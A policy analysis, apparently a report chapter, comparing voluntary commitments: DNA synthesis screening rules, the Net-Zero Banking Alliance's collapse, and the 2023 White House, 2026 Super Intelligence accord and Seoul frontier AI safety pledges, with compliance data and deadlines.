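The White House issued the replacement on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a much stricter system. Federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also test the suppliers. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

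This fixes the self-certification problem, but the policy does not take full effect until October 2027, NIST's part in it depends on future budgets, and a later president could revise it. It also still covers only people and institutions that take federal money. NTI notes that a supplier with both federal and private customers may choose to screen everyone, but nothing requires it to. A person planning an attack does not need federal funding, so the policy protects the public only to the extent that suppliers apply the same checks to customers it does not cover.

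Closing that gap would take an act of Congress. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bipartisan bill in January 2026 that would require screening across the private market. In June, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) from scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening. A House bill followed on August 31 and went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

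Britain published screening guidance in October 2024, but it is voluntary and has no enforcement comparable to the US funding condition. The government has since named mandatory screening a priority. IFP cites an estimate that a British mandate would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, mostly by making a pandemic less likely. Any such estimate depends on a guess about how likely a pandemic is.

The European Commission went further in December 2025 and proposed a law that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders. Companies that didn't comply could face penalties of up to 5 percent of their annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. As of late 2026, none of the US, the UK or the EU required every supplier to screen.

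National laws may also cause leakage. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warns that buyers may turn to cheaper foreign suppliers that do not have to screen. Mehta and Hopkins are more optimistic because US buyers make 30 to 40 percent of worldwide purchases, and foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep selling to them. They think US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That estimate has the same weakness as the consortium's 80 percent, since a supplier that never sells to Americans could ignore the rules and still fill a dangerous order.

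China has no national screening policy and is home to 33 percent of the companies that make gene-length DNA, by IFP's count, compared with 25 percent in the United States and 11 percent in the EU. If every company outside China screened and none inside it did, 67 percent of companies would screen, well short of IFP's goal. Some of the largest Chinese suppliers, including BGI and Tsingke, have joined the consortium and attest that they screen. Until China requires screening, reaching the goal will depend on how many smaller Chinese companies also screen, either by choice or to keep foreign customers.

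## The collapse of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Unlike the gene synthesis consortium, which has kept its members but struggles to reach the companies outside it, the Net-Zero Banking Alliance attracted members easily but could not keep them. Its members promised to cut the greenhouse gas emissions they financed to net zero by 2050, with removals of greenhouse gases balancing any emissions that remained. Most of these emissions came from the banks' borrowers, such as power companies and steelmakers. The alliance began in April 2021 and closed in October 2025, after many of its biggest members had left within a nine-month period.

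The finance arm of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP FI) launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with 43 banks on the eve of a climate summit hosted by President Biden. UNFCCC's *New Financial Alliance for Net Zero Emissions Launches* (2021) put the founders' combined assets at $28.5 trillion. According to UNEP FI's *43 banks launch net zero banking alliance*, each bank had 18 months from joining to set targets for 2030, starting with the most polluting sectors it financed. Within 36 months, its targets had to cover all or most of nine sectors, including coal, steel and agriculture. Each bank also had to publish its emissions every year.

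Near its peak, the alliance had 145 members in 44 countries, with $74 trillion in assets, or 41 percent of the world's banking assets, according to UNEP FI. The members' share of loans to polluting companies could have been higher or lower than that. An oil company that a member turned down could still borrow from a bank outside the alliance.

### Complaints from both sides

The alliance first came close to losing its American members in 2022. A UN campaign called Race to Zero, which accredited the alliance's pledges, had set strict targets for phasing out coal, oil and gas. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) cites press reports that some US banks threatened to leave over the legal risks. By February 2023 the campaign's requirements no longer applied, which annoyed Triodos, a Dutch bank specializing in green lending. The American banks stayed for almost two more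 years.

The legal risk came mainly from antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors to refuse business. In October 2022, Republican attorneys general from 19 states began investigating the six largest US banks over their membership. Texas and several other states also had laws against giving public business to banks that boycotted fossil fuel companies. The alliance stressed that each bank set its targets independently, which made an illegal agreement harder to prove. But a bank under investigation had to pay lawyers and hand over documents even if it would have won. Membership therefore carried a burden that banks outside the alliance avoided, the opposite of a member-only benefit. AI developers that agree on safety limits could face similar accusations.

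In early 2024, the members voted to tighten their rules. A bank's targets now had to cover the emissions of companies it helped to sell shares and bonds, as well as those it lent to. UNEP FI (2024) reported that the vote comfortably cleared the required two-thirds majority. Triodos and two other green banks complained that the wording still gave banks too much leeway. The change mattered most to the big Wall Street banks, which earn large fees from selling securities and had until November 2025 to comply. It may have made leaving more attractive to them, though politics better explains the timing of their exits.

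### From the first exits to the final vote

Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024. Goldman Sachs left the alliance in December, and the rest of the six largest US banks had left by early January, before Trump took office. The banks gave little public explanation. Morgan Stanley, for example, said that its commitment to net zero had not changed. Insurance Journal (2025) linked the departures to allegations by US lawmakers that membership broke antitrust rules, and the campaign group Reclaim Finance accused the banks of fearing criticism from the new administration.

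Six Canadian banks left next, and six Australian and Japanese banks had left by the spring, according to *Tracking the Net Zero Banking Alliance*, an archive kept by BankTrack, which campaigns against fossil fuel lending. Roughly 120 members remained.

On April 15, 2025, the alliance announced that its members had voted to loosen the rules. Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* compared the old and new texts. The earlier versions said banks "shall" set targets, while the new one only recommended them. The old limit of 1.5°C of global warming became "well below 2 degrees, striving for 1.5." The alliance's chair, Shargiil Bashir of First Abu Dhabi Bank, said 90 percent of members supported the changes and that he hoped more banks would now sign up.

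Furness (2025) reported in *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target* that Bashir told Reuters the stricter rules no longer matched the slow pace of change in the wider economy. The complaint was reasonable, because a bank can't easily make its loans cleaner than the economy it lends to, particularly in countries that still build coal plants. But Triodos announced its departure the same day, calling the new rules "watered down." The alliance had now lost some members because its commitment was too demanding and one because it had become too weak.

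The looser rules did not stop the departures. HSBC left in July, and Barclays and UBS left in August. All three were founding members, and HSBC's chief executive in 2021 chaired the banking task force that helped launch the alliance. HSBC said the alliance had already done its work of helping banks set their first targets. Barclays said more directly that, with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support Barclays' transition.

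On August 27, the alliance paused its work and asked members to vote on replacing the membership organization with published guidance that any bank could use. Its steering group called this the most appropriate way to keep supporting banks worldwide (UNEP FI, 2025). The members agreed, and the alliance ceased operations on October 3.

### Whether members had cut their lending to polluters

Sastry and colleagues tested whether membership had changed what banks did while the alliance was still growing. They used the European Central Bank's loan registry, which covers nearly all bank lending to companies in the euro area. Of the 331 banking groups in their sample, 34 had joined. Members had average assets of 446 billion euros, compared with 30 billion for the rest. Mining, a category that includes coal, oil and gas, made up 1.39 percent of members' worldwide lending in 2018, compared with 0.47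 percent for other banks.

To allow for this self-selection, the researchers asked whether members, more than other banks, moved their lending away from the sectors they had targeted. Suppose a member's loans to steelmakers fall by 5 percent after it joins, while its other loans fall by 2 percent. The bank has shifted away from steel by 3 percentage points. If banks outside the alliance made the same shift, joining had no effect. In their strictest test, the researchers compared members' and non-members' loans to the same company, so that a steelmaker needing less money would not make a bank look greener.

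They found no sign that members had pulled back. In the strictest test, members' lending to targeted sectors rose by about 1 percent relative to the comparison, statistically indistinguishable from no change. The data rule out a cut of more than 2.7 percent. Members did not charge polluting companies noticeably higher interest rates, and they were slightly more likely than other banks to take on new borrowers in targeted sectors.

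The alliance's founding commitment favored working with customers to reduce their emissions over withdrawing finance, so Sastry and colleagues also studied the borrowers. Companies whose main lender joined were no more likely than others to set climate targets. Among 844 companies with verified emissions, those tied to members cut emissions by about 1 percent more than the others, but the margin of error runs from a cut of about 7 percent to an increase of about 5 percent. The paper's abstract says its estimates "rule out even moderate-sized effects." That is fair for the lending results but too strong for emissions, where a useful reduction could have gone undetected.

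The loan data also end in 2023, about two years after most members joined, and ten of the 34 banks had not set targets by that September. A bank with a 2030 target might have planned to make most of its cuts later. Rachedi (2025), in *Discussion of "Business as Usual"*, adds that the events of 2020 affected large and small banks differently, which could distort a comparison between them. He also notes that mining's share of lending fell at both groups of banks. Perhaps all of them were becoming greener, and those outside the alliance said less about it. Sastry and colleagues likewise reported in an earlier draft that members reduced credit to the sectors they targeted, but no more than other banks did.

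Some studies of other climate policies have found that banks cut lending. Sastry and colleagues cite work by Green and Vallee, and by Jung and colleagues, that found banks withdrawing from coal mining. They also cite Altavilla and colleagues, who found that banks with climate commitments charged higher-emitting companies more interest, but only 0.0155 percentage points more for a company with substantially higher emissions for its size, or about 155 euros a year on a loan of a million euros. The coal results are more encouraging, and a bank that promises not to finance coal mines has less room to interpret its promise than one that promises to align its whole portfolio with a distant goal.

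The alliance defended its record by pointing to members' targets. When it began, no bank had set a 2030 target for a polluting sector in line with the 1.5°C limit. By May 2024, 118 members had published targets, including 97 percent of those whose first deadline had passed, according to the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's *2024 Progress Report* (2024). The figures came from an unaudited survey of members. The report gave no total for the change in financed emissions because too few banks had published comparable data. It shows that the alliance got banks to make plans, which is a real change in conduct but only an intermediate step toward lower financed emissions.

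### How one exit led to the next

Membership seems to have improved banks' reputations. After joining, members' scores from MSCI, which rates businesses on environmental and social conduct, rose by more than half a grade on average. Sastry and colleagues compared only members, so a general rise in scores could explain part of the increase. Rachedi asks why every bank didn't join if members gained a better rating without changing their lending. One answer is that membership also created legal and political problems, which grew after 2022 and were worst for banks with American business.

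The reputational benefit also depends on who else belongs. A bank gains more from an alliance that includes JPMorgan and HSBC than from one that both have left. This can produce *serial exit*, in which each departure makes the next one more likely. Suppose an alliance has five banks, and membership is worth 1 unit to each bank for every member, including itself. Membership is then worth 5 units to each bank. If the burden of membership is 4.9, 4.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5 units for the five banks respectively, all of them stay.

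Suppose a political campaign raises the first bank's cost from 4.9 to 5.1. That bank leaves, which reduces the value of membership to 4 for the others. The second bank's cost is 4.5, so it leaves too. Membership is then worth 3, and the third bank leaves, followed by the fourth and the fifth. A cost increase of 0.2 for one bank has ended the alliance, although the other four banks' costs stayed the same.

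In the ten-lab game, exits stop when four labs remain, because each of the four knows that the pledge would fail without it. The banks had no such stopping point. A bank that valued the alliance mainly for its reputation had less reason to stay after each departure. A minimum participation clause would probably not have kept the American banks in either, because they were under pressure to leave whatever the others did.

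Loosening the rules can stop this process if it lowers the cost of membership by more than it lowers the value. Suppose that after the first bank leaves, the others weaken their promise and each saves 1 unit. The second bank's cost falls to 3.5, so it stays if membership is still worth 4. But customers and ratings agencies may be less impressed by a weaker promise. If each member now adds only 0.75 to the value of membership, belonging to the four-bank alliance is worth 3, and the second bank leaves anyway. The real alliance's concession in 2022 may have delayed some departures. By 2025, the alliance required less of its members, but those that remained were also a less prestigious group.

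A sister alliance for asset managers, the firms that invest other people's money, survived by loosening its requirements further. It suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. In October, it announced that it would no longer ask members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025). A group can keep its members this way, but membership is then very weak evidence of what they will do.

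The banks' departures do not prove that the alliance collapsed because each exit prompted others, since Trump's election affected all the banks at once. His administration withdrew the United States from the Paris climate agreement and encouraged fossil fuel production, which made lending to oil and gas companies more attractive and climate promises riskier. Banks in Canada, Japan and Europe with large American businesses may have been responding directly to Washington, in which case they would have left even if Goldman Sachs had stayed. Barclays' statement is the best evidence that departures influenced one another, but a bank worried about American politics would also have found that explanation convenient. The case therefore cannot show whether the alliance would have lasted under a government that supported its aims.

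An article in Changemakr Asia, based on interviews with more than 80 executives at banks, oil companies and campaign groups, gives politics a smaller role. It argues that the alliances never made much business sense and that the banks needed little pushing to leave. The lending study partly fits this view, since banks that had barely changed their lending had little to lose by leaving. It also weakens the attorneys general's argument that membership proved banks were depriving fossil fuel companies of credit, although the study covers European banks, not the American ones under investigation.

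Some former members kept their targets. CIMB, a Malaysian bank that had helped run the alliance, said it would keep using the guidance, according to Eco-Business' *As NZBA shuts down membership model, Southeast Asian banks reaffirm decarbonisation efforts*. Later that month, however, TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025) reported that 61 percent of the banks it assessed had no policy to encourage their most polluting customers to change. In *Netherlands*, Triodos's chief economist, Stegeman (2025), argued that banks retreat from voluntary promises that become costly, and called for binding rules. A year before it closed, the alliance had told governments that commitments like its own were "no substitute for climate-related policies in the real economy."

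## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

AI companies made their first major safety pledge to a government at the White House on July 21, 2023. They accepted much looser terms than the banks in the net-zero alliance had, with no deadlines and no organization to collect progress reports. Seven companies signed that day: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September. Apple followed in July 2024, after unveiling its Apple Intelligence features.

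The pledge contains eight commitments. In the two on safety before release, companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behavior, a practice called red-teaming, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. In the two on security, they promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. In the other four, which aim to earn public trust, they promised to build tools for marking audio and images as AI-generated, publish what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society such as bias and loss of privacy, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

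The text left some of the hardest decisions unresolved. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that it did not explain how red-teaming results should affect a decision to release a model. A company could find that its model gave useful advice on making a pathogen and release the model anyway without clearly breaking its promise to test. The text was just as vague about model weights, which companies were to release "only when intended." Meta let anyone download some of its most advanced models, while most of the other companies were more reluctant to do so, and a stricter rule would probably have driven away a signatory.

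The companies said they intended to keep their commitments until regulation covering the same issues came into force. Ee and O'Brien could not tell whether the pledge would lead to such regulation or hinder it.

### Which models the pledge covered

The July text applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier." Its examples of the frontier were GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2, all made by signatories. The pledge therefore started with the developers of most of the leading American models, although only seven companies had signed.

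Under this definition, companies that joined in September, such as Adobe and Salesforce, might never build a model more powerful than everyone else's, so the promise might never apply to them. The White House therefore changed the scope to models more powerful than any the signing company had already produced.

Suppose the industry's best model scores 100 on some test and a smaller company's best scores 60. If the smaller company builds a model that scores 80, the July wording exempts it and the September wording covers it. The September wording covers every model that the July wording covers, because a model that beats the whole industry also beats its maker's earlier models. But both versions exempt a new model that scores 95 if its maker already has one that scores 100, even though the new model is more capable than the smaller company's 80-point model, which the September wording covers.

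The 16 signatories did not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer. The White House chose whom to approach, so their absence doesn't show that they refused.

### How the companies scored

The first reviews were mixed. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signatures, quoted the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Stein-Perlman said a reward program with such exclusions still arguably complied because the commitment was worded so vaguely.

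The commitments also included testing for self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. Meta replied that it tested whether its models could carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed compliance much more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outside experts red-team its models. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

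Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed the cases where they differed. Before that discussion, the two agreed 76 percent of the time. Random yes-or-no answers would match about half the time, so this is a lot of disagreement, and much of it came from the pledge's wording. One indicator, for example, is whether a company takes steps to protect children. Meta earned that point for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

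The average score was 54 percent, according to the published version by Wang and colleagues. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent, or four points out of 30. The paper's full version has an average of 53 percent and gives these scores for each company:

| Signed | Scores (percent) | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69 |
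| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Palantir 47, Cohere 43, Scale AI 40, Adobe 37, Stability AI 37 | 45 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13 |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the published average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The full version's detailed table instead gives Palantir all three points, leaving ten companies at zero and raising the average to 23 percent.) A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights but kept quiet about how, because describing security measures in public can help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, so companies can evidently disclose something.

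Some of the high scores are just as hard to interpret. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because the eight that made no audio or image models automatically received full marks. Without those automatic points, the overall average would be about three percentage points lower. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models could do, but companies also do this to advertise their models.

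The companies differed more on the more demanding indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. They were also the only two whose red-teaming covered every risk listed in the pledge. None of the 16 companies earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

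### Why early signers and Forum members did better

Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association. Its aims include identifying good safety practices and enabling independent, standardized tests of models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum also publishes technical reports, partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments. It gives competitors a place for discussions of risks that antitrust concerns might otherwise have discouraged. Unlike the nuclear industry's INPO, it does not send teams to inspect its members.

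The Forum's six members were the six highest scorers, averaging 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. They were also six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023, so the effect of signing early is hard to separate from the effect of belonging to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the Forum, and its score of 37 percent was below the average for the September group. This suggests that the date of signing mattered little, but Inflection is a single case and an unusual one, because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024.

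Forum membership directly explains only a small part of the gap. Under one indicator, companies earned a point for belonging to a group that shares information on risks, and they did so largely through the Forum. That indicator accounted for about 3 percentage points of the 34-point gap.

A better explanation is that the White House wrote the pledge for companies like the Forum's members, which build frontier models, employ large safety teams and publish long reports about each major release. Several of the later signatories mostly use or adapt other companies' models, so a promise to protect model weights is less relevant to their business. Wang and colleagues likewise suspect that the commitments better fit the first group's existing practices. The first group also had two more months to publish evidence, but this probably made little difference because both groups had over 15 months.

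A company without its own frontier model cannot do much of what the White House asked, whereas the utilities that joined Climate Challenge late could have cut their emissions as the early joiners did. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to each company or to its role in the industry. The White House did this in 2024, when a pledge against AI-generated sexual images gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations because they run different platforms.

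### What the scores cannot measure

The scores measure how much a company has disclosed about keeping its promises, which can be very different from how much the pledge changed what it does. A company that tests its models thoroughly but discloses nothing about it gets no credit. A company also gets full marks for disclosing that it does everything on the list, even if it already did so before the pledge and the pledge changed nothing.

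The researchers looked for actions taken since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed and 18 months before Apple did. Some of those actions must have predated the signatures. For example, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, according to its own report on the model. When it promised in July to use outside experts, it was already doing so.

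Measuring the pledge's additional effect would require comparing signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, as emissions reports allowed researchers to do for Responsible Care. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and the developers that didn't sign had published no standardized record of their safety work.

The pledge's signatories had promised to establish or join a forum for safety standards, and four of them launched one five days later. They are unlikely to have organized it that quickly, so the forum and the pledge probably came out of the same discussions. Amazon and Meta joined ten months later, which is slightly better evidence that the promise mattered, but both companies also had commercial reasons to want a say in the industry's standards.

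Wang and colleagues propose that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did to meet each commitment, so that outsiders can judge whether their conduct changed. Anthropic has published a page listing its commitments alongside the actions it has taken. Such a page makes a company's claims easier to check, though the company still decides what counts as meeting a commitment.

When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, no one formally cancelled the commitments that the Biden administration had obtained in 2023. Leaving them in place made little practical difference, because no one was in charge of checking them.

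### A voluntary request backed by other powers

Trump made his own request for voluntary cooperation in June 2026, in an executive order that encouraged developers of advanced AI to give the government, and some companies that run critical infrastructure, access to new models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order was mainly about cybersecurity. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help attackers, and early access gives defenders time to fix those flaws. The order also called for classified tests of AI models and a clearinghouse for information on AI and cybersecurity, according to a summary in the policy database AGORA (*Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026).

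The order explicitly did not require developers to get a license before releasing a model. Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

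Pre-release access remained voluntary in the narrow sense that the order set no penalty for refusing. But a developer deciding whether to refuse also has to consider what else the government could do to it. Suppose early access would do a developer 10 units of harm through delays and exposed trade secrets, and a forced withdrawal would do it 100. The developer is better off cooperating if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of a withdrawal by more than 10 percentage points. A developer might have considered a forced withdrawal almost unthinkable until it saw one on June 12.

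The government can impose export controls on a single company, whereas the threat of a law disappears for every company at once. A developer that refuses to cooperate therefore cannot count on its rivals' cooperation to protect it, which removes much of the temptation to free ride. The Danish and British tax breaks for signatories of environmental agreements worked the same way.

Those governments, however, published their terms in advance. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework it had developed for reviewing frontier models. The letter argued that Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own rules, and that the public needed a way to hold the government accountable. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework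 in early November. While the terms are secret, a developer cannot be sure how much cooperation is enough, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat all developers alike.

The events of June make any later signature harder to interpret. If a developer shares its models because it fears export controls, its behavior may have changed a lot, but because of the government's powers rather than the voluntary commitment. A future administration less willing to use those powers might get much less cooperation from the same request. The events do not show that Anthropic lost its models because it had refused a voluntary request, or how other developers would have behaved without that example.

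### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. All but SpaceX had signed the 2023 pledge.

The one-page document has four parts. Each company promises to put "robust internal controls" on its technology and to hire an independent external auditor to assess whether they work. A committee of its board then reviews its internal and external auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The fourth part is internal monitoring, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The rules include cybersecurity and biosecurity measures,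 according to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

The auditor and the board committee address a weakness of the 2023 pledge, which made nobody responsible for checking whether companies kept their word. But an auditor who reports to a company's directors might tell the public nothing. The board's review is also less valuable if the directors are not independent. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so its directors would be judging the work of a chief executive who can replace them.

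Zuckerberg was also the accord's main author. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that he began thinking about it at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. He had been talking with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to him. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026) reports that he then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent a draft to the other executives before they met Trump for lunch. Huang helped gather support, and two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that he and administration officials also helped shape the text.

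Unlike Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Zuckerberg had distanced his company from calls to slow AI development, according to *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). He told reporters that the accord was a start, and one "that the whole industry could come to." A text that everyone will sign cannot require more than the least willing company will accept, and having one of the more reluctant companies write it is a quick way to find that limit. The accord does not limit what companies may build or release. The companies had already taken some of its measures in some form or promised them, so it may add little even if all six comply.

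Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. Bezos stepped down as Amazon's chief executive in 2021, so he may not have been in a position to commit the company. Both companies signed in 2023, belong to the Frontier Model Forum and scored well above average in the assessment by Wang and colleagues. That record makes it less likely that they stayed out to avoid safety work, but it does not explain why they did. Their presence at the lunch shows that access to the president was not limited to signatories.

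Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. The text suggests that it may eventually make sense to turn its four steps into law. But on the day of the signing, Trump promised never to stifle the technology and rejected calls for "guardrails." That weakened the threat of a law and gave the companies less reason to concede much.

Congress was a more plausible threat. Three days after the signing, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for a Congress controlled by Democrats. Companies might sign a modest accord with a friendly president partly to show a less friendly Congress that they were already acting, which would fit Glachant's model. The timing is suggestive, but OpenAI's Hugging Face hacking incident and public fears about AI had also given the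 companies reasons to act.

Outside experts disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought its intention balanced innovation with regulation. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research institute on technology and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and changes to the competitive race could reduce the risks. Pascal's objection is the hardest to answer with a better-written accord, because an audit alone cannot make a company wait while its competitors release new models.

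### Deadlines and what they leave open

The accord originally set no dates, but the six companies agreed to some on December 3 at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
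|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 pledge. By January, each company should be able to name its auditor if a journalist asks. A missed date would embarrass both the company and the White House, which published the list. Embarrassment is a real penalty for companies that want customers and officials to trust them, but Responsible Care's early years show how little it can achieve by itself.

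Companies must hire an auditor by the end of December, but the most important step, finishing an audit, has no deadline. The board meeting is only an aim, and if it takes place by the end of January, the directors may have little to review. Of the items on the list, a company has to publish only its roadmap, so it could meet every deadline without publishing any audit findings.

Each company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards must be in place, and it sets those standards itself. Suppose one company requires every model to pass a test for help with biological weapons before release, and another requires only that staff "consider" such risks. Both could pass an audit against their own standards, but the second would pass much more easily. Certification did not measurably reduce accidents in Responsible Care, where members at least shared the same codes. If six companies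 follow six different standards, an outsider will learn even less from knowing that they all passed.

The accord has no penalty for missing a deadline, failing an audit or ignoring its findings, and no procedure for expelling a company. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as a "nonbinding accord." The government could still use other powers to punish a company, as Anthropic had learned in June, but neither the accord nor its deadlines specify when it would.

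The absence of Microsoft and Amazon may at least help researchers estimate the accord's effect. If the six signatories hire external auditors by the end of December and the two holdouts do not, the accord probably made a difference. If all eight do, the result is harder to interpret. The holdouts might have planned to hire auditors anyway, in which case the signatories might have too, or they might have felt pressure to match their competitors. Comparing eight companies cannot settle the matter, but it would provide some of the evidence that the assessment of the 2023 pledge lacked about whether signing changed what companies did.

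## The Seoul commitments, their Chinese counterpart and the Paris Call

The White House pledge of 2023 had no deadlines, so outsiders could rarely say that a company had failed to keep it. The next major pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, set a deadline. The British and South Korean governments announced it on May 21, 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies had agreed to it: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, xAI and the Chinese startup Zhipu. Each promised that, before the following summit in France, it would publish a *safety framework*, a document explaining how the company will identify and control severe risks from its most advanced models.

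The signatories also affirmed a list of "current best practices." The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that this list repeats all eight White House commitments in slightly different words. Nine of the 16 companies had already made those promises in 2023, so only the rest of the document was new for them.

### Thresholds and a promise to stop

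Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. The company could base them on what a model can do, an estimate of the risk or the safeguards in place. It had to explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples, and outsiders were supposed to be able to assess whether a model had crossed one. If a company could not bring a model's risks below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all."

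That promise was stronger than anything in the White House pledge. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. Suppose one developer will not release a model that adds more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, while another sets its limit at 1 in 100. Each then builds a model that adds a 1 in 500 chance. Both developers keep their word, but the first loses sales by withholding its model, and the public is still exposed to the danger when the second releases its own.

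The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. A signatory a few months behind the leaders could argue that its thresholds do not yet apply to any of its models. The July 2023 White House pledge had the same weakness, which officials fixed for the companies that joined that September.

### Who met the deadline

Four more companies joined on February 7, 2025: Nvidia, the US startup Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). The Paris summit opened three days later. The 20 signatories' records at the end of 2025 were as follows.

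| First safety framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google (May 2024) |
| Between the two summits | Magic and Naver (2024); Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft (February 2025) |
| Draft in time, final version late | xAI (February and August 2025) |
| In 2025, after joining that February | Nvidia |
| Nothing published | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
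| Unclear | IBM, Samsung |

The last two rows rely on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which lists 12 signatories that published a framework and six that did not. IBM and Samsung are in neither group.

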